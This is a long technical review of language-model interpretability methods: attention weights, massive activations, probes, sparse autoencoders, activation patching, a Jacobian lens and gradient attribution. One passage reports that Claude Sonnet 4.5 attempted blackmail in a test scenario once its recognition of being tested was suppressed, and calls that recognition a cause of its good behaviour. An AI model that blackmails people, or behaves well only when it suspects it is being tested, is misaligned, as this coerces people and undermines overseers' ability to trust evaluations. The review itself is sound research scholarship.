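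The original network's attention weights helped the simple network in all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. The weights from the adversary, the network trained to attend differently, worked much less well in three tasks. In the anaemia task they worked just as well, which suggests that two different patterns can sometimes be equally informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also report that the trained adversaries' weights differed less from the original attention than weights chosen separately for each text did. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different patterns for question answering and sentence inference.

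The two sides still disagreed about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a heatmap to identify the words responsible for a prediction, which it can't do if a very different heatmap gives the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter regarded attention as one of several possible explanations. The stricter standard is more useful for research on mechanisms, because the aim is to find out which of the possible computations a particular model performs.

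### What carries over to transformers

Some of the 2019 results depend on the use of recurrent networks, which can move information between words without attention and so may perform well with equal attention weights. Transformers need attention to move information between words. Language models also choose among tens of thousands of tokens instead of two classes, so it should be harder to rearrange their attention without changing any output probability. Serrano and Smith warn that their test, which counts changed decisions, is too coarse for such models because almost any change might alter the top token.

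The problem of mixing does carry over, and it is probably worse in a deep transformer. After the first layer, the vector at a position no longer describes only the word printed there, but a heatmap still labels the position with that word. Suppose that in layer 1 the third token gets most of its new information from the first token, and in layer 2 the last token attends to the third with a weight of 0.9. A heatmap of layer 2 highlights the third token, although the information that arrives may be mainly about the first.

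A related problem occurs in the Mary and John circuit. The second "John" directs the name mover heads towards "Mary" through heads in earlier layers, so it can determine the answer even if the name movers pay little attention to it. A researcher who looked only at the name movers' heatmaps would see which name the model copies, but not why it copies that one.

### A weight is not a contribution

Since a weight leaves open what the value vector contains, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes multiplying the two and measuring the length of the result. If f(x(s)) is the value vector at position s after the head has transformed it for output, then

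output at t = Σ A(t, s) f(x(s))

contribution of s = A(t, s) × ‖f(x(s))‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. One with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much, although a heatmap would show it as a faint mark beside a bright one.

Length is still an incomplete measure, because the vector's direction also matters. Two contributions of length 3 that point in opposite directions cancel out. A long contribution may also be at right angles to the direction that separates the logits of "Mary" and "John", and so have no direct effect on the choice between them. A researcher can measure the part of each contribution along that direction, but this leaves out what later layers do with the contribution.

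Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao and colleagues named this an attention sink. The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even when no token has useful information for it. If all the scores are equal over 100 tokens, each token has a weight of 0.01, and the head adds an average of 100 unrelated vectors to the residual stream. If the first token's score is 8 higher than the others, it gets about 97 percent of the attention. The head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream, provided the first token's transformed value vector is short. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. It also tends to have a few extremely large activations, known as massive activations.

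With a sink, the model may therefore need a token's position without using the word's meaning. If a researcher blocks attention to the first token, each of the other 99 tokens in this example goes from about 0.03 percent of the attention to 1 percent, and the head starts writing the unwanted average. The output might change a lot, but that would not show that the model had been relying on the first word's meaning.

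Sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured average attention at increasing distances in several language models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, a token 95 places back received about an eighth as much attention as a token five places back. A token 100 places back received 3.7 times as much as the one five places back, because in their samples it was the first token of the text. They excluded that distance from the rest of their analysis.

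### Changing attention to see whether behaviour follows

Dangal and Shakya also changed the attention weights to test the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context from earlier in the text. If so, more attention to these tokens might help the model retain context. The researchers added a constant, δ, to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer. With δ = 2, average attention to them at a distance of five tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 (16 percent) in OPT-1.3B, another Meta model, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 (24 percent) in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

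GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, by at most 3 percentage points in either case. A larger LLaMA model got worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than controlling it.

The intervention is weaker evidence than it seems. The check for a rise in attention covered only a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The rise is also oddly small. Setting δ to 2 multiplies a token's share by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights. In a single head, that would produce a rise of only about 20 percent if the boosted tokens already had around 80 percent of the attention. Later layers may have offset much of the change, or the average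 may have hidden it. More fundamentally, a model can use attention without benefiting from more of it. A trained model may already give these tokens about the right amount of attention, and applying the same boost to every head could disturb some useful patterns while strengthening others.

Dangal and Shakya also compared attention with performance on a retrieval task, in which the model had to prefer the right name over three distractors. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 percent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. LLaMA's attention also falls more steeply with distance, so the difference is in the direction you would expect if attention and retrieval were linked, although Dangal and Shakya present it as evidence against a link. Stronger evidence against a link is that both models did better at longer distances, where average attention is lower. This evidence is still uncertain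 because increasing the distance also moved the competing facts further apart.

Averages over all heads and layers can't show whether a few particular heads matter, so researchers also remove heads one at a time. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for the 144 heads of BERT and found that most contributed little to performance. Every head's attention weights add up to 1 whether or not the head matters, so a heatmap looks as definite for a dispensable head as for an essential one. As with other single ablations, though, redundancy can make an important head look dispensable. Removing a head also removes its value vectors, so blocking attention between two chosen positions, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their study of verbal confidence, tests more directly whether the model uses that route.

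### Learning which heads to trust

Running ablations for every new text is slow. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method called AT2, which uses ablations once to learn how much weight to give each head. During training, it removes random subsets of tokens from the input and measures how much the model's output changes. It then finds one coefficient c(h) for each head h, so that a weighted sum of attention predicts those changes:

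estimated influence of token s = Σ c(h) × A(h, s)

where A(h, s) is the attention that head h gives to token s. Suppose token X gets 0.8 from one head and 0.1 from another, while token Y gets 0.1 and 0.6. A plain average ranks X first (0.45 against 0.35). If the learned coefficients are 0.1 and 2, Y comes out far ahead, with 1.21 against 0.28.

AT2's estimates were about as reliable as those of methods that run new ablations for every text, and AT2 was several times more efficient. It worked even in settings where a plain average over heads and layers was quite inaccurate. Using the estimates to remove unimportant passages also improved models' answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Attention patterns therefore contain information about which tokens a model depends on, but a researcher needs ablations to find out which heads provide it.

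The coefficients don't describe the mechanism. A head could receive a high coefficient because its pattern resembles that of another head that produces the effect. Each head's coefficient is also the same for every text, though the head may matter only for some. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using each head's average attention to an image region to predict the effect of ablating that region. Its training examples include only cases where the model answered correctly, so the predictions may be less reliable when the model is wrong, which is often when people most want an explanation.

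AT2 doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. To find that out, a researcher has to take apart the queries and keys. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties, then the attention score is a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out layer normalisation and constant terms,

q(t)·k(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i) × b(j) × M(i, j)

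where a(i) is the strength of feature i at position t, b(j) is the strength of feature j at position s, and the head's parameters fix M(i, j). In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used this kind of decomposition to explain individual attention scores.

For the Mary and John prompt, such an explanation could show why the head attends more to "Mary", which the heatmap doesn't show. If the last position contains a feature for "a name comes next" with strength 2, both names have a "name" feature with strength 3, and M is 0.5 for this pair of features, each name gets a score of 3. If a second pair, "avoid John" and "John", adds −3 to the score for "John", the head gives "Mary" about 95 percent of the attention that the two names share. The explanation's quality depends on the list of features, and the explanation covers only the attention score, not whether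 the head affects the output.

### Attention compared with other ways of highlighting text

To compare highlighting methods, researchers need cases where they know which text the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built such cases in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* by giving five models passages that contradict what the models had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good method should highlight that word.

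The researchers scored each method by the reciprocal of the answer's rank among the highlighted tokens, so first place scores 1 and fourth place scores 0.25. The attention of one selected head in the last layer averaged only 0.147 with a single contradictory passage. A method they call MechLight also displays the raw attention of one head, but it searches every layer for the head that most directly raises the logit of the model's answer relative to the competing answer. Its median score was 0.345, slightly higher than the 0.310 of integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. With two contradictory passages, MechLight averaged 0.526, integrated gradients 0.436 and last-layer attention 0.162.

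Because MechLight and the last-layer method both display a single head's weights, most of the gap between them must come from the choice of head. MechLight selects a head based on what it writes to the output, which accounts for the value vectors that a plain heatmap leaves out. But it requires the researcher to know the competing answers in advance, which is rarely possible in open-ended text. When Sun and colleagues gave the models two long passages, both MechLight and last-layer attention tended to highlight the earlier one, even if the answer came from the later one. Integrated gradients and token ablation had the opposite bias.

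*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tests whether the words an attribution method highlights are enough to preserve a model's output, and whether removing them changes it. Huang and Chan found that existing scores were biased toward methods that highlight more text. In one test, random highlighting kept an average of 80 words, while highlighting based on attention kept only 17. They therefore rescaled each method's scores so that all methods kept the same expected share of words. The table gives average scores over five datasets for the two main models they tested, a Llama and a Mistral model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Higher scores are better.

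| Method | Keeping highlighted words, the two models | Removing highlighted words, the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Random highlighting | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.779 and 0.499 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.768 and 0.507 |
| Best method for that model | 0.505 and 0.467 | 0.919 and 0.520 |

Attention was nearly as good as the best method at finding words that help to preserve the output, but no better than chance at finding words whose removal changes it. Redundancy could explain the difference. If a review contains five negative phrases, any two may be enough for a negative verdict, so removing two may not change the verdict. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention scores, value vectors and gradients, did best in the removal test for both models, though its lead was tiny for one model.

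### Testing a claim that starts from a pattern

An attention pattern alone can show which tokens a head attends to. For example, it can show that a head consistently attends to the previous token, or that it behaves like an induction head on repeated text. It can also be evidence against the claim that a head gets information directly from a particular token. If the head's weight on that token is almost 0, it takes almost nothing directly from that position, unless the value vector there has a very large norm. To claim that the head passes on a name, a researcher also needs the transformed value vectors, which show what the head writes and whether this favours one logit over another.

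Showing that the model uses the name requires an intervention, which can separate a token's content from the route it takes. Huang and Chan separate them by perturbing the input in two ways. In one, the model recalculates its attention, so the output may change because the heads now attend to different tokens. In the other, they keep the attention weights from the original run, so the change comes mainly from the altered value vectors. For the name mover heads, a researcher could replace the value vector at "Mary" while holding the attention pattern fixed, then restore it and move the attention to "John" instead. If either change makes the model favour "John", that is strong evidence that it uses the route. If neither does, backup heads may have taken over, and the researcher would have to repeat the test with those heads held at their original activations.

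## What can activations show, and when does a model use what can be read from them?

A transformer's later layers receive information about the prompt only through activations from earlier layers, so any information the model uses at layer 20 must be present in some form in the activations entering that layer. No other measurement has this guarantee, which is the best argument for studying activations, even though much of what they contain may go unused. Researchers either summarise activations with statistics or train a tool to read particular properties from them.

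### Norm, variance, sparsity and effective rank

The simplest summaries of activations need no labels. The norm of an activation vector is its length, so (3, 4, 0, 0) has a norm of 5. Its sparsity is the share of coordinates that are zero or close to it, which is one half for this vector. Variance measures how much a coordinate, or a direction made up of several coordinates, changes from input to input. Sparsity depends on the choice of axes, since a rotation can turn (3, 4, 0, 0) into (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which has the same norm and no zeros. Sparsity is therefore more informative inside an MLP, where the network applies a function to each unit separately, than in the residual stream, where a layer can read any direction.

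Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of activations occupies. The researcher stacks the vectors for many tokens into a matrix and computes its singular values σ(i), which measure the size of the data along a series of perpendicular directions. Then

p(i) = σ(i) ÷ Σⱼ σ(j)

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i))

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. The values 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, although the data still extend in four directions and the three small ones may carry most of the model's information about the text. Some researchers square the singular values first, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) do in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. Squaring lowers the second effective rank to 1.003, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

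### Massive activations

Trained language models often have one such dominant direction, and a few activations can produce it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median at that layer. In their tests of Meta's LLaMA2-7B on short sentences, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a layer were massive. The largest was about 2,000, against a median of 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

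To find out what these numbers do, the researchers overwrote them at the layer where they first appear. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
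| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. A researcher who ablated only with zeros would conclude that massive activations are the most important numbers in the model, while one who replaced them with their averages would conclude that they hardly matter. Both results are correct, because the model depends on a large value in these places, but that value is nearly the same for every text and so gives later layers almost no information about the current one. Sun and colleagues compare it to a bias, a constant that a network adds whatever its input. They also found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, and that models trained with explicit key and value biases did not develop them.

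Another group traced how the values arise. In most of the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, examined, one or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. The middle blocks barely alter them, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the early block is an MLP that multiplies two projections of its input. For an affected coordinate k, its output is roughly

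output(k) ≈ λ(k) × (s·x)²

where x is the normalised input, s is a direction that the affected coordinates share, and λ(k) is very large. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output, so the few tokens that line up with s produce enormous values in all these coordinates at once.

The derivation assumes that, for these tokens, the MLP's activation function passes its input on almost unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this assumption roughly holds in only one of six models. The formula may therefore describe Llama 2 7B better than language models in general. The evidence for the abrupt onset is stronger, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge within one layer.

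Massive activations have a predictable effect on effective rank. Let M be the squared norm of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular value satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The proof is short, because σ₁² is the most that any single direction can capture, and the first token's own direction already captures M + αR. Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,000 and 100 other tokens have norms of 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 10,000, so one direction accounts for at least 99 percent of the total even if α is 0.

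This explains why measured entropy falls sharply in the middle layers of many models. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. The fall in entropy is weak evidence for their description of the middle layers as a phase of compressed computation, because the entropy would be close to zero even if the 100 ordinary tokens in the example above all pointed in different directions. Recalculating the entropy without the first token would show whether the ordinary tokens had become more alike.

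The ablation also doesn't show that attention sinks require massive activations in every transformer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changing how a model normalises its residual stream can suppress the massive activations while keeping the sinks. It also reports that either can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. LLaMA3 8B's sinks seem to depend on massive activations because of the model's design and training.

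### Changes in geometry during training

Researchers also track these statistics across checkpoints to look for changes that the loss curve doesn't show. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this for two public model families, OLMo and Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured effective rank and how quickly variance falls off from the largest direction to the smaller ones, and found three phases in the same order across models. The representations first collapse during a brief warm-up. They then spread over many more directions in an "entropy-seeking" phase, while memorisation of short token sequences peaks. Finally, in a "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates in the dominant directions again and performance on downstream tasks improves.

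Effective rank goes down, up and down again in this account while the loss mostly falls, so it contains information that the loss doesn't. But it is a poor measure of ability, because a model can have the same effective rank while the rank is rising and while it is falling. In post-training, too, neither expansion nor compression is simply better. Li and colleagues found that training on example answers or on human preferences expanded the geometry, which improved performance on familiar kinds of input but made the models less robust on others. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards compressed it, which raised rewards but made the outputs less varied. So far, the evidence linking these changes to memorisation and task performance shows only that they happen at the same time.

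Massive activations make such curves harder to interpret. In two Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw massive activations, low entropy and attention sinks appear together around step 1,000 of 143,000. An early fall in effective rank may therefore reflect little more than the growth of one token's vector, unless researchers exclude that token.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, do leave it out, along with any other token of unusually large norm. They describe each document at each layer with two numbers:

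u = |δ|² ÷ √(tr C²)

d = (tr C)² ÷ tr C²

Here δ is the difference between the document's average activation and the average over the other documents, C is the covariance of the token activations within the document, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Documents are easy to tell apart when u is large. The second number, d, is the participation ratio. It is the effective number of directions in which a document's token activations vary, and it equals k when the variation is spread equally over k directions.

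In eight trained models from five families, the documents moved into a small region around u = 1.08 and d = 117 within the first few layers and stayed there. A d of 117 is far from the near-total compression that the first token produces in other statistics. The researchers also made 156 untrained networks with the same architectures but random parameters. Most of these drifted with depth towards a state in which either all the tokens in a document look alike or different documents look alike.

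Song and colleagues interpret the training of Pythia-1.4B as a phase transition. After enough training, the layers begin to pull a document's state back when it strays from the central region. Average loss would not describe this change in how the deep layers transform activations. But loss already separates trained from untrained networks, because untrained networks predict text very badly. To show that the transition adds information beyond loss, researchers would need checkpoints on either side of it that have nearly equal loss but differ in some ability.

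### Large variance does not mean importance

All these statistics give more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, but the model may not. Suppose a layer stores two properties, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, as the vector (10a, b). The variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so a accounts for 99 percent of the total. If the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 1, both properties affect its output equally. A researcher who kept only the direction of greatest variance would lose b.

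Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2024 that when networks learn to compute several features equally well, the simpler features and those learned earlier tend to take up much more of the variance in the activations. A feature's share of the variance therefore reflects the history of training as well as the feature's role in the finished network. Methods that compare two networks by the overall similarity of their activations may mostly be comparing these simpler or earlier-learned features.

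### Reading a property with a probe

If a researcher knows which property to look for, a probe can find it even in a direction with little variance. To build one, the researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, such as Spanish and French passages, and saves the activation h at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe then estimates

P(Spanish) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ turns a score into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, leaving the model alone, and the researcher tests the probe on passages it has not seen. According to Barez and colleagues, this approach flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information that activations contain, from parts of speech to sentence length.

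A probe can be highly accurate for several reasons. If 90 percent of the passages are Spanish, a probe can score 90 percent by always predicting Spanish, regardless of the activations. A flexible probe, such as a small neural network, might also compute the property from simpler information in the activations. For example, if the activations identify each word, a large enough probe could learn a table of which words are nouns. Its accuracy would then reflect the training labels more than anything the model had computed.

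Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so "dog" might always have label 3 and "run" label 7. Because the labels are unrelated to language, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a large probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on the control, its selectivity is only 5 points. If a linear probe scores 95 and 70 percent, its selectivity is 25 points, so its result is better evidence that the activations make parts of speech easy to read, even though its accuracy is slightly lower.

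Selectivity concerns what the probe contributed, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Each later component reads only certain directions of the activation h. If the model stores a property along a direction d, and a component that takes in r·h has r·d = 0, changing the property has no direct effect on that component. If this is true of all the components that determine the answer, a probe could identify the property correctly every time even though the property doesn't affect the answer. The confidence probes for Gemma also left open whether the model uses what they detected.

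One way to test for use is to delete the direction that the probe found:

h′ = h − (w·h ÷ w·w) × w

After this step, the probe gives the same output for every input. If the model's behaviour changes, that is evidence that something in the probe's direction w mattered, though w may also pick up correlated properties. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or it may read a different direction from the probe's, because training the probe rewards any direction that separates the labels.

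### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only what a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to discover the features in the activations by itself. It rests on the idea of superposition, which is that a model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and using only a few at a time. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write the two halves of the network as

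f(i) = ReLU(W(h − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ

ĥ = b_d + Σ f(i) d(i)

The first line turns the activation h into feature strengths, with ReLU replacing negative values by zero. The second rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions d(i), of which there are many more than h has coordinates. W, b_d and b_e are learned parameters. The standard training objective is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f(i)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises feature strengths, so that only a few features are active at once. The directions have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

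The penalty influences which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose a model represents a comma as "punctuation" plus "comma", two perpendicular directions with a strength of 1 each. Using one feature for each direction adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by learning a comma feature that includes the punctuation direction, and its general punctuation feature may then fail to activate on commas. This is called feature absorption. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature from a smaller dictionary into several narrower ones. In both cases, the list of features changes even though the model is the same.

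The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different seeds, and only about 30 percent of the features were shared. An autoencoder's dictionary of features is therefore one of many workable descriptions of the activations, and a missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

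Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance as its share of the total feature strength on an input. The ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of total feature strength, and for more than 30 percent in some autoencoders. Across hundreds of autoencoders, they also found that dominant features were harder to interpret and more redundant. An average that counts every feature equally hides these problems, because rare features that are easier to interpret outnumber the dominant ones.

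Zhang and Wang also point out a flaw in a common test of whether a feature has a single meaning. In this test, a language model writes an explanation of the feature, then uses it to predict where the feature is active in other text. If the feature responds to two rare triggers, such as Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on 0.01 percent of tokens, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of containing neither. An explanation that mentions only Socrates would then pass. Their own measure is also limited, because a feature with a large share of the strength may not have a large effect on the output. They acknowledge that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use.

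If a sparse autoencoder's features match the model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should do well when ordinary probes do poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 in settings with few labelled examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. They compared the results with simple methods such as a linear probe on the raw activations. Probes on autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods brought no consistent improvement.

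This is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders by default for classification. It is weaker evidence about whether the features are real, because the autoencoder computes its features from the activation and so can't add information that a good probe of the activation would miss. The features are most useful for suggesting properties that nobody had thought to label. Researchers test whole dictionaries by replacing h with ĥ and measuring how much of the model's performance remains, but that doesn't validate any single feature.

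### When patching a direction misleads

Since neither a probe nor a dictionary establishes use, researchers patch the direction they have found. They copy the activation's component along a unit vector v from a source run into a base run and leave everything else as it was:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) × v

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can succeed for the wrong reason. Take an activation with two coordinates. The first follows a property of the prompt but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output strongly but is 0 on both prompts. Let the source be (1, 0) and the base (−1, 0), and patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The component along v changes by √2, so

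h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The patch has converted a difference in an ignored coordinate into a change in a dormant one, which neither prompt had activated. The result can be mistaken for evidence that v stores the property and that the model uses it. A method that searches for the direction with the biggest effect is likely to find directions that combine ignored and dormant coordinates in this way. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the Mary and John task and on factual recall.

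In the example, replacing the whole activation gives (1, 0) and has no effect on the output. Researchers should be suspicious when replacing part of an activation has a larger effect than replacing all of it, and they can check this easily.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. A small change to the example makes their first point plausible. Suppose the model writes the property along (1, 0.2), so the source activation is (1, 0.2) and the base activation is (−1, −0.2), and later layers still read only the second coordinate. Most of the direction (1, 0.2) lies along the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output. But patching along this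 direction turns the base activation into exactly the source activation, so the model gives the output it would normally give for the source.

The reply is convincing about the definition, since a direction is not misleading merely because part of it is inactive. But the original warning still applies to patches that create activations the model would not produce on its own. In the first example, the patched point (0, 1) lies outside the activations either prompt produced, while in the second it is the source activation itself.

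### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic propose a way to read activations that needs neither labels nor a learned dictionary. It extends the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate layer. Later layers change how information is represented, so the logit lens works poorly in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix:

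J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h_l(t)

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h_l))

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the activation at layer l and position t affects the final activation at position t or any later position t′. It is averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts. W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the usual rescaling. The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, in an average context, make the model more likely to output now or later.

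The lens averages over contexts to separate what the model could write about from what it is about to output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5, it finds 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

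To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, the researchers swapped one concept for another. Each token has a lens vector, and two of them together form a matrix V. The swap is

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c holds the activation's two coordinates along those vectors and c′ is the same pair exchanged. If "spider" has a coordinate of 3 and "ant" 0.5, "ant" gets 3 and "spider" 0.5, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. With this change, the model's answer went from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, a swap of the unspoken intermediate produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

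The lens selects directions for their average effect on the output, so it is unsurprising that changing them changes the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also derived concept directions without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about each concept. They split each direction into the part that a few lens vectors can rebuild and the remainder, then swapped each part separately in Sonnet 4.5.

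| Test | Variance in the lens part | Success, lens part | Success, remainder | Success, remainder with lens part held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model chose (target in top five) | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question (target ranked first) | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The small part had most of the effect. Across whole activations, the lens vectors never explained more than 10 percent of the variance, so this is a good example of a low-variance component that matters in a large model. The result doesn't fully answer the sceptic's objection, because the split still uses the lens. More independent support comes from where the swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent of the model's depth, as expected if the model computes the intermediate first.

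Anthropic invited a public review, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which considers another way a model might answer questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with "capital city" and never compute "France" as a step. The reviewer thinks the timing result counts against this, but adds that in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some prompts. The reviewer accepts that the models store intermediate variables which many later computations can use, and treats the lens as a rough approximation to that store. The reviewer also expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single token and to report some that aren't there. These errors should matter more for interventions than for reading, because an ablation removes only part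 of a concept and a swap also adds the error in the vector.

In another of the paper's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a test scenario. When the researchers removed lens directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour. The reviewer thinks an effect probably exists but calls the experiment confounded, because suppressing these words also changes the model's written reasoning, which could then alter its decision.

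A reader also compared the lens with a simple baseline, though only in a comment below the review. The reader used the lens to detect whether a Qwen model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746 on new data, against 0.690 for a method that used only word frequencies, and the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

The clearest evidence that a model can leave readable information unused comes from passages in Spanish that never name the language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all the tasks the researchers tested. When they swapped it for "French", Sonnet 4.5 identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But with the same swap, it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The model must use some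 information about the language to write Spanish, but it evidently doesn't need the representation that the lens reads. An intervention can therefore prove that a model uses a representation in one task without showing whether it uses that representation in others.

Broader ablations fit this division. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification but reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

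A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and the line break didn't move when the researchers swapped the lens directions of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

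## Do gradients find the components that cause a behaviour?

Replacing an activation is the most direct test of whether a model uses it, but each replacement requires a separate run of the model. With gradients, researchers can estimate the results of thousands of replacements from a single backward pass. The estimates are usually accurate for attention heads but often inaccurate for MLPs and the residual stream.

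### Four scores from one gradient

M is again an output score, such as a logit difference. A component has activation a on one prompt and a′ on another, so replacing a with a′ changes it by δ = a′ − a. Researchers build four scores from the gradient g = ∂M/∂a.

| Score | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | g | The change in M per unit of change in the activation |
| Gradient times activation | g·a | How far M would fall if the activation were zero |
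| Attribution patching | g·δ | The change in M from replacing a with a′ |
| Integrated gradients | ∫₀¹ g(a + tδ)·δ dt | The same change, using gradients along the whole path from a to a′ |

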